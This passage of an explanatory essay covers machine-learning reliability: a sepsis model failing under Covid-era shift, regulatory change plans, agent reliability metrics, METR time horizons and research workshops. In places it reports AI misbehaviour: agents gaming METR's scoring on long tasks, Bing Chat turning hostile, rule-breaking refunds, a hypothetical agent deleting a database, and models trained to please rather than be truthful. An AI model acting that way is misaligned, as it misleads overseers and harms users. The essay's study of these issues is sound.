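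Staff could tell without a statistical test that the data had changed, and the alerts were clearly adding to nurses' work. Establishing how far accuracy had fallen was much harder. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts could have been correct, and confirming which would have meant reviewing records during an emergency.

The other responses would have helped little that month. Earlier versions of the model had also been trained on data from patients without Covid-19. Retraining would have required data from many Covid-19 patients with known outcomes, which did not yet exist. Entropy minimization would probably have made the model more certain that fever meant sepsis. Switching off the alerts meant abstaining on every patient, which was reasonable because doctors and nurses could still diagnose sepsis themselves. It would have been riskier in a hospital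 that depended on the alerts.

In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### Approved plans for changing a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reviewed Epic's model, so the hospital and the company could change it without asking the agency. The maker of an FDA-authorized medical device normally has to apply again before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That rule discourages makers from retraining a model, even when its accuracy is falling.

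A law of December 2022 offers an alternative, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorizes both, it can later make the planned changes without a new application. The plan is optional, but a significant change outside it still requires one. According to the FDA's final guidance, from December 2024, a plan should have three parts:

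- A description of each planned change, including whether it will apply to all devices or differ between hospitals.
- A protocol for making the changes, which covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria set in advance and release the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

The device also has to keep its original purpose. A plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining on each hospital's own patients if the new version detects at least 80% of the sepsis cases in a local test set and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The plan could not allow changes that turn the model into a test for heart failure.

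The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. A change doesn't require a new conformity assessment if the provider planned it and documented it in the original one. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.

These plans suit retraining better than test-time adaptation. A maker can test a retrained model on labeled cases before releasing it, but Tent produces a slightly different model after every batch, with no labels to test it on. A plan written in 2019 could not have described the patients of April 2020, but it could have specified who watches the alert rate, who has the authority to switch the alerts off, and what evidence they need before switching them on again.

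## Whether more capable language models and agents are more reliable

Language models are trained on much of the public web and used to draft contracts, repair software or book flights, often as agents with access to a browser or a database. Their training data and uses are harder to describe than those of a sepsis model, whose maker can specify the patients in the data and the one condition it predicts. Newer language models do much better on tests of these varied tasks, but researchers disagree about whether their reliability has improved as much.

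### Old definitions and open-ended tasks

Researchers have not agreed on how to define which requests are out of distribution for a language model. A definition based on exact wording would include nearly every long request, because nobody has written the same words in the same order before, while one based on subject would include almost none, because the web has something on nearly every topic. A useful definition would lie somewhere in between.

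It is also unclear which training distribution to compare a new task with. Developers train a model on web text, then on examples of good answers, then on tasks with rewards. A request to cancel a hotel booking on an unfamiliar website may resemble plenty of web text but none of the rewarded tasks.

The engineers' definition of reliability is also hard to apply to agents, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study presented at ICML. The definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and stated operating conditions. An agent that gives a customer the right refund without checking who the customer is has succeeded by one standard and failed by another. An agent may also encounter any web page or instruction, and the software and data around it keep changing. Nobody can calculate its failure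 rate the way a manufacturer can for a pump, so Rabanser and colleagues measure several aspects of its behaviour instead.

Reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks because there are more chances to make a mistake. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete 100 steps only 37% of the time. To complete them 99% of the time, it would need to be right on 99.99% of steps. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so this calculation is often too pessimistic. A model's behavior can also get worse over the course of a conversation. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became argumentative or hostile in some long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting their length.

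### The same task, run again

An agent can give different results when nothing about the task has changed. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but the output can vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word.

Rounding is one reason a model can give different answers to the same prompt. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may group users' requests differently each time, which can change the order of its additions. If two words are almost equally likely to come next, the small difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer.

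Average success rates do not show this variation. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. Agent A always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the others, while Agent B has an independent 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success in three runs | 70% | 97% |
| Three successes in a row | 70% | 34% |
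| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

Researchers call the second row pass@3 and the third pass^3. The last row is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. For agent A, p is always 1 or 0, and both values give 1. For agent B, p is 0.7, which gives 0.4² = 0.16.

Which agent is more useful depends on whether someone can easily check the result. A programmer with good automatic tests can run agent B until its code passes. An airline can't give a customer three refund decisions and keep the best one, so it would prefer agent A, because its staff can learn where that agent fails and avoid using it there.

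Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each task in the mixed third half the time, its consistency would be 0.67, and it would succeed three times in a row on 37.5% of all the tasks.

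Measuring consistency takes many runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. With five runs, agent B would score 0.33 on average instead of 0.16, because chance alone often produces four or five successes. Their scores therefore tend to make inconsistent agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four dimensions of reliability they took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of their twelve metrics runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

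The four consistency metrics compare an agent's outcomes, the kinds of action it takes, the order of those actions and the resources it uses across runs. Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests on one run, then searches, edits, reads and tests on the next. It uses the same actions equally often, so it scores 1 for kinds of action. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of four steps, so it scores 0.5 for order. The resource score is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of the amount used divided by its mean, averaged over types of resource. An agent whose runs cost $2 on average, with a standard deviation of $1, scores 0.61.

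Each of the three robustness metrics is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes are tool failures, such as a search that times out; harmless format changes, such as a new way of writing dates; and reworded instructions. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when users reword their instructions scores 0.9.

Three metrics measure predictability, using the confidence the agent states after finishing each task. The first is 1 minus the expected calibration error, and the second is 1 minus the Brier score. The third measures discrimination as an AUC, which is the chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure.

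Safety here means limited harm when something goes wrong. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule. The other metric is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, where a low-severity one counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The two combine as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity)

An agent that commits a medium violation on 10% of tasks scores 0.95. One that behaves perfectly on 99 tasks and deletes the company's database on the hundredth scores 0.99. Because averages hide rare disasters in this way, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score:

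overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Within consistency, outcomes, actions and resources count equally, as do the three metrics within robustness. Predictability is represented by the Brier score alone.

### What the tests found

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and people usually get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change or cancel bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

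The researchers also ran each task with five rewordings. They injected faults with a probability of 20% in the tests of tool failure. A language model judged whether agents had broken rules, which adds some uncertainty to the safety results.

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy had risen much more. The separate measures moved differently:

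| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | low for all models, with no reliable improvement |
| Same actions on repeated runs | similar kinds of action, but in varying order |
| Same cost on repeated runs | large variation, especially on GAIA |
| Tool failures and format changes | most models near the maximum |
| Reworded instructions | large differences between models, modest recent gains |
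| Calibration | clear improvement |
| Discrimination | better on τ-bench, no clear gain on GAIA |
| Breaking rules | far fewer violations by the newest models |

Oddly, agents cope well with broken tools but struggle with casually worded requests. The injected faults may have been too easy, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the format changes agents meet in practice. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

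Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy. On GAIA's harder questions, costs became less predictable for most models, and Gemini and many Claude models took more actions.

Errors in a benchmark can also distort its reliability scores. The full set of τ-bench tasks includes some with faulty answer keys, so an agent that confidently solved a task could be marked wrong and look overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks improved calibration scores but did not reliably change consistency or robustness.

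### Whether the metrics hide progress

Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. They accept that greater capability could eventually bring reliability, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Some researchers similarly expected scale to make image models robust.

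The small rise in the overall score is weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems, because the score may not have been able to show much progress. Handling tool failures and handling format changes each make up a ninth of it, and most models were already near the maximum on both. Another two-ninths depend on whether an agent takes similar actions and spends similar amounts on every run, which many users don't care about. Safety improved markedly but isn't included in the score.

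Outcome consistency doesn't depend on those weights, but it gives an agent that always fails a task the maximum score on that task. Suppose an old agent always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the others. A new one always solves the same 40% and solves each of the others half the time. Average success rises from 40% to 70%, and the rate of three successes in a row rises from 40% to 47.5%. Consistency falls from 1 to 0.4, even though the new agent is at least as likely as the old one to succeed on each task.

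This may partly explain why small models look so consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Both explanations could be true, and reporting how often a model succeeds three times in a row, alongside its consistency, would help separate them.

The Brier score has the opposite bias, since greater accuracy alone can raise an agent's predictability score. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence gets 0.75 for predictability. One that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% gets 0.91, although it is no better at telling its successes from its failures. This bias makes the weak overall trend more surprising.

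The evidence is also narrow. It comes from two benchmarks, one with 26 tasks, each run with a single set-up of tools and instructions. The newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are now at least a generation old. The results are better evidence of particular weaknesses, especially varying outcomes and poor discrimination on open-ended questions, than of a general law that greater capability brings little gain in reliability.

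Those weaknesses matter less when a person checks the output before acting on it. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still save time for a programmer who reviews its suggestions, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds unattended. Consistency also isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use.

### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

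METR measures agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time human experts take, not the time the agent takes. It times experts on software tasks, then fits a curve for how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

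tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 and its predecessor o3. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |

METR describes the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons as very similar. If both grow at the same rate, an agent becomes more reliable on any given task but no more reliable at the limit of its ability. If GPT-5's curve kept its shape and its 50% horizon grew tenfold, to about 23 hours, its success rate on a 25-minute task would rise from 80% to 96%. A user who then moved on to tasks of just over four hours would again see a success rate of 80%.

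This removes much of the apparent conflict with the Princeton results. METR counts successes, which have become far more frequent on tasks of a fixed length. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from the success rate, and by their measures it had improved much less.

An 80% success rate is still low for unattended work. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success gives a time horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The half-minute estimate therefore only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

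The estimate for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to establish that the gap widened, although the table seems to show this. METR corrected an error in its method in March 2026, which lowered the model's 50% horizon to about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At the lower end, the ratio would be about 5, close to GPT-5's.

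Long tasks are the main source of this uncertainty. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, so gaming the scoring inflates the results. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

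Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 fall in the 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight improvement in ability can lengthen the horizon considerably.

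The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. As of October 2026 it had no 80% figures for newer leading models, so nobody can yet use METR's data to check whether the 50% and 80% horizons are still growing together.

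METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the Princeton study, was not surprised that models struggled with open-ended tasks.

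### Agents at work inside companies

Agents look less reliable in data from real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models.

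In September, The Rundown AI noted two limits of OpenAI's earlier figures. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. For example, if 50 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 62.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

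In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such company data with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on real tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

The comparison shows how poorly a benchmark horizon predicts performance on ordinary work, but it doesn't isolate the agents' reliability. Naam's benchmark horizons are reconstructions, not METR's own measurements. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear rules for success, while employees' tasks depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of them, an agent would need to succeed at 94%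 of the rest to reach 80% overall.

The gap persists in newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. This result is evidence against the idea that high benchmark scores make a model dependable at real work. However, it concerns the quality of the work and doesn't measure variation between runs, so an agent could fall short in the same way every time.

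### Trained conduct in unfamiliar situations

Developers also train models to behave well, such as by being honest and respecting a user's instructions. They can train on only a small range of situations, so they rely on the good behavior carrying over to other situations, which is a form of generalization under distribution shift.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations, using older Claude models and a test made up of fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test raised its score there but didn't improve its conduct in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation oneself. Training on stories about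 AI systems behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

The first result resembles the shortcuts that image models learn. A model can learn to recognize a certain kind of dilemma and the expected response without learning a principle that applies elsewhere. Advice may work better because the model has to practise giving reasons that apply in many situations. However, a near-zero rate on one set of fictional dilemmas doesn't establish how a model would act with access to a real company's files.

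Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less optimistic in December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from people who work on the problem, not a measured failure rate, and it is consistent with the May results, in which some training carried over and some did not.

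In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), Liu and colleagues make the link between shift and safety more formal by matching particular causes of shift with particular safety problems. In some pairs, a method for handling the shift also helps with the safety problem. In others, each problem can be rewritten as the other, so methods transfer in both directions.

Covariate shift and data pruning (training on a small, well-chosen part of a dataset) form one pair. In both cases, a model learns from one distribution of inputs and has to do well on another. A developer who prunes data chooses the training inputs, but under covariate shift has to accept them and weight them. Liu and colleagues count pruning as a safety topic because cheaper training lets more researchers examine advanced models. That connection is rather loose, and their four safety categories (security, fairness, trustworthiness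 and wider access to AI) don't specifically include how a model is trained to behave. Their mathematics therefore supports the general approach more than its use for a model's character.

There is also an objection to treating conduct this way, because research on distribution shift usually measures whether a model still gives the right answer when conditions change, and so treats failure as lower performance. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Such an agent has kept its abilities under the new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal.

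Underspecification answers part of this objection. Suppose a training procedure rewards answers that please a reviewer. A model that has learned to help and one that has learned to please would score equally well as long as reviewers reward only helpful answers, but they would behave differently when a user wants to hear something false. A stress test could distinguish them only if its designers thought of that situation and could tell which answer was right. Anyone can check the labels in the waterbirds example, but when an agent recommends a research plan that will take two years to show results, its user may have no way to tell whether the recommendation is right.

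## How far joint workshops shape the research agenda

Funders of workshops and publishers of their results have made large claims for them. CSER, a co-sponsor of the NIPS 2016 edition of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, wrote that these workshops "embed safety in the wider field". The series foreword to the 2009 book on dataset shift calls the NIPS workshops an "incubator" for important new ideas.

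Joint workshops shape the research agenda only if people from companies and universities meet there and then change their research in ways they would not have otherwise. There is good evidence that they meet, but it is much harder to show that anyone's research changed because of it.

### How a workshop gets its place

A NeurIPS workshop begins as a proposal of up to three pages, plus two about its organizers. For the December 2026 conference, teams had to apply by 6 June. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues ask each team to answer "Why now?", list the problems it wants solved, and explain how the workshop would help solve them. A team may have at most eight organizers, and nobody may join more than two proposals. The chairs advise teams to mix career stages, countries and backgrounds, "bridging academia and industry", but no rule requires a company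 to take part.

NeurIPS and ICML rejected most workshop proposals for 2026. NeurIPS received 454 valid proposals and accepted 102 (22%). At least two reviewers read each proposal, and the chairs then balanced the programme across research areas. ICML received 247 proposals, up from about 150 in 2025, and had places for 44 (18%). Its two chairs, Neu and Paquette, read all the proposals themselves. They first chose about 70 that they believed would all have made great workshops, then selected from those partly by what they call their personal taste as scientists.

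At least 60 of the ICML proposals had some form of "agentic AI" in the title, and eight of the accepted titles mention agents. If all eight came from that group, at most 13% of the agent proposals succeeded, compared with at least 19% of the others. The chairs favoured less fashionable topics, but agents still took nearly a fifth of the places. That share may be justified, since agents fail in ways that older systems didn't.

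The rules favour subjects that already have enough researchers for a day-long workshop. A NeurIPS team has to supply a list of reviewers and an estimate of attendance, and the chairs say they found it hard to support proposals without any confirmed speakers. A proposal on a problem that very few researchers work on is therefore unlikely to be accepted. The rules also favour novelty, because the organizers of a recurring workshop have to explain how the next one will differ. This is awkward for distribution shift, where the real reason for another workshop may be that nobody has solved the problem since 2006. The novelty requirement may be one reason why old problems keep returning under new titles.

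Workshops also face more competition for participants' time than they used to. NeurIPS's *2006 Workshops (December 8–9, 2006)* (2006) lists 24, and the NIPS (2016) workshop book lists about 50. The 2026 conference will have 48 over two days in Sydney alone, so each will be held on the same day as about 23 others.

### What companies and universities bring

Companies know how their systems fail in use, which outsiders can rarely observe. At the NIPS workshop in December 2016, speakers from Google gave the first two talks. Martin Zinkevich presented rules for reliable machine learning, which he had drawn from practice around the company, according to *Rules of Machine Learning* (2017). D. Sculley then presented a checklist for testing systems in production. Yishay Mansour later presented a theory of prediction as a game against an adversary who may corrupt the data only according to a fixed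 list of rules. The day ended with a discussion of why machine learning is hard to make reliable in practice.

Companies also have data that benchmarks can use. Two employees of the drug discovery company Recursion helped write WILDS, the benchmark of natural shifts, and one of its ten datasets consists of about 125,000 of Recursion's images of cells from 51 batches of experiments. Small differences between batches change how the cells look, so the dataset tests whether a model can still recognize the effect of altering a gene when the laboratory repeats the experiment.

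Money and computing power come mostly from companies too. RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, paid for ten travel grants and the prizes at the 2026 drift workshop. Computing power matters more, because few universities can afford to train a large model from scratch.

University researchers supply much of the theory, and they can publish results that a vendor would not welcome. For example, Epic's sepsis model performed much worse in tests by a University of Michigan team than in the company's own figures. Universities also supply students, who do much of the research. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues encourage every workshop to accept very short papers, partly so that people outside the usual conference circuit can take part.

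### Who takes part

University researchers alone organized the December 2016 workshop and the 2025 workshop on unreliable data, while staff from several companies helped organize the 2026 workshop on drift.

Teams with no company members still invited people from companies, including speakers from Google in 2016. Affiliations also understate the contact between academia and industry, because many participants have worked in both. According to *Connecting Methods and Applications*, Suchi Saria was affiliated with both Johns Hopkins and the company Bayesian Health when she took part in the 2021 workshop. One panellist, Andrew Beck, had been on the Harvard faculty before he co-founded PathAI, which applies machine learning to pathology. In 2025, NeurIPS listed one speaker under both Cisco and Yale, and it also listed a panellist who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta.

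Some of the submitted work also addressed industrial problems. The NeurIPS programme for 2021 includes posters on distribution shift in tire design, in sensors for turbines and compressors, and in the behaviour of airline customers during Covid-19. University researchers would have had trouble finding some of these cases on their own.

### The 2006 workshop and its book

The editors of the 2009 book had also organized the 2006 workshop, and they wrote that the idea for the book originated there. Most of the chapter authors had given a talk at the workshop or been in the audience.

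In *Back from NIPS 2006*, a blog post from four days after the workshop, Corfield (2006) describes a question he raised there and later took up in his chapter of the book. The organizers had asked for talks that would start a discussion. Corfield asked the audience how well researchers had managed to build background knowledge into their algorithms, and in particular whether frequentists, who treat probability as a long-run frequency, had been more imaginative about this than Bayesians, who treat it as a degree of belief. The frequentists in the room said yes.

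Corfield also heard about classifiers that still work after an adversary has deleted some of their inputs, and about guarantees for transferring a model from financial news to medical text. The book has chapters on both kinds of problem.

Much of this research had begun before the workshop. The opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues cites papers on covariate shift from 2000 and 2005. Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis had published their method for deleted inputs at ICML earlier in 2006. The groups around Shai Ben-David and Arthur Gretton, who each contributed a chapter, both had papers on the subject at the main NIPS conference that week, so they must have started months earlier to meet the deadline. Another workshop, held the day before, was about testing learning systems for deployment, so others shared the organizers' concern.

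The book's clearest contribution was a common name, "dataset shift", which Moreno-Torres and colleagues adopted as their general term in 2012. The WILDS paper still cites the book as a reference on the subject. The methods would probably have appeared without the workshop, but they might have stayed scattered for longer.

### The long wait for realistic data

Hal Daumé, who studies language processing, came away from the 2006 workshop thinking that researchers were starting to understand the theory, but he had seen almost no practical results that convinced him. Most of the experiments used unrealistic datasets, although he believed plenty of real data was available. He made an exception for the work of Ben-David and John Blitzer.

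Some realistic work followed quickly. In 2007 Blitzer and colleagues published a dataset of Amazon reviews of four kinds of product, so researchers could, for example, train a model on book reviews and test it on reviews of kitchen appliances. The same year, Daumé published a method that gives a model three copies of every feature: one for both sources of text, one only for the old source and one only for the new. The model can then learn that "the" is an article everywhere, while "monitor" is usually a verb in financial news and a noun in writing about computers.

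Daumé's method is close to Ben-David's remark at the workshop that one can always add a feature naming the source of each example. The method may not have come from the workshop, though, because Daumé wrote at the time that he had thought about this point years earlier and was already running experiments.

His complaint did not change the field as a whole either. Fourteen years later, Koh and colleagues still found real-world shifts under-represented in commonly used datasets. They listed several realistic datasets from 2007 to 2011, including Blitzer's, that had fallen out of wide use, partly because they were small. Many papers at the time instead used artificial shifts, such as recoloured digits.

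WILDS was an attempt to correct this. It appeared in December 2020, a year before the first Workshop on Distribution Shifts, so it did not come out of the workshop. Its two lead authors, Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa, later helped run the workshop, where Sagawa gave the opening remarks and Koh moderated the final panel. The workshop gave the benchmark's authors a way to interest other people in the same problem.

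There is some evidence that this worked. One poster at the workshop extended WILDS to unlabeled data, but 14 of its 18 authors had worked on the original, so it provides little evidence about outsiders. *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, by Kazuki Irie and colleagues, is better evidence because none of them had worked on WILDS. They found that small changes to the training settings considerably improved ordinary methods' results, mainly on the satellite images. They could have posted their findings online without a workshop, but corrections of this kind are hard to publish at a main conference.

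Sculley's checklist spread more widely than most workshop papers. *What's your ML test score* (2017), a reader's notes on it, praised the checklist for covering everyday problems that the machine learning community seldom discussed. Google staff published a longer version in 2017, and by 2019 it was part of a course for engineers, as Full Stack Deep Learning's *ML Test Score* (2019) shows. Google's knowledge did reach people outside the company, but the checklist seems to have changed what engineers learned more than what researchers studied, and Google had other ways to publish it.

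Organizers can also wait years for the work they request, as happened with monitoring between the 2016 calls and the 2026 drift workshop. The spread of deployed systems explains that timing better than the earlier calls do, since by 2026 many more companies were running models that could drift.

### What experiments on meetings have measured

Following individual cases can't establish what would have happened without a workshop. A few studies of other academic meetings have come closer.

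In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting at short notice. Raquel Campos, Fernanda Leite Lopez de Leon and Ben McQuillin used this as a natural experiment and estimated that the cancellation made people who would have attended 16% less likely to write a paper together. In a second study of the cancellation, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin found that presenting a paper at the meeting made it five percentage points more likely to be cited within four years.

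In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, published in 2017, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers interested in a grant to 90-minute sessions where they could learn about each other's work. Being in the same session raised the chance that two people would apply for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%, an increase of 75%.

That is a large relative increase from a very small base. A workshop with 100 participants contains 4,950 possible pairs. If the Harvard figures applied, about 8 of those pairs would work together without the workshop and about 14 with it. Six more collaborations could matter a good deal in a small field. But the Harvard researchers had a grant to apply for and met in a structured session, while a workshop participant may spend most of the day listening to talks.

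These studies measured who works with whom and which papers people cite, but not which questions people choose to study. There seems to be no comparable study of machine learning workshops.

ICML's selection process would make a comparison possible. Neu and Paquette rejected about 26 workshop proposals that they considered good enough to accept. Researchers could compare how many papers appeared on the rejected topics over the next few years with how many appeared on the accepted ones. The comparison would be imperfect because the chairs made their final choices partly by topic, but it would still be much better evidence than a sponsor's description of its own workshop.

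### Whether companies have too much influence

If workshops do shape the agenda, it matters who influences them. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

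In a 2022 study, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS. The share with company-affiliated authors rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. Only 15% of the papers explained how the work met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had an organizer with current or recent ties to a big technology company.

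None of this proves that companies have distorted research on reliability. Generalization was among the most common values in the papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, and companies have their own reasons to want models that work in new conditions. The risk of distortion is greater for questions that a company might prefer nobody asked, such as whether its product works as well as advertised or who should pay when it fails.

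Reliability workshops have some protection from company influence. Academics ran the 2016 and 2025 workshops at NeurIPS without company organizers. NeurIPS also bars reviewers from judging proposals that involve anyone from their own organization, which for a large corporation includes its staff worldwide. Such rules can prevent direct favouritism, but they don't help when a professor avoids a question because only a company has the computers needed to answer it.

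Research networks and grant-makers also fund workshops. PASCAL, a European research network, supported the 2006 workshop. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, recommended $3,500 for best-paper awards at an ICLR workshop on trustworthy machine learning. Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning* (2025) records a grant of $12,545 for an ICML workshop on AI governance. These sums are tiny for an AI company but substantial for a one-day meeting whose speakers are mostly unpaid.

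Foundations also have their own priorities. In his call for the December 2016 workshop, Steinhardt thanked Open Philanthropy and two Cambridge centres, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The call listed value learning, or how a system can learn what people want from it, alongside robustness, awareness, adaptation and monitoring. These funders were worried about long-term risks from AI, and value learning was a central interest of people with that concern. The final programme no longer listed it as a main topic but still included a talk on learning objectives. The sponsors may have influenced the choice of topics, but several organizers already worked on such questions, so it is at least as likely that the sponsors picked a workshop they agreed with.

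### Familiar speakers and missing papers

A small circle of speakers can make a subject look more settled than it is. Neu and Paquette noticed that many of the proposals about agents named the same people. ICLR now limits each speaker to two proposals. Zamzmi and colleagues tell speakers not to give the same talk at several workshops, and complain about long lists of "celebrity" speakers with little connection to the topic. ICLR's limit mainly restrains organizers who want a famous name to help their proposal, and it still leaves room for people like Saria, who can bring problems from hospitals to theorists and back.

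The lack of proceedings is a more serious obstacle to judging influence. Writing soon after the 2006 workshop, Daumé couldn't easily find a list of its papers, though he thought some of them were good. The NeurIPS page for that workshop now has little more than a title, four names and a paragraph. If someone took an idea from a poster there and used it without citation, it would be almost impossible to trace. The surviving evidence may therefore understate the influence of workshops.

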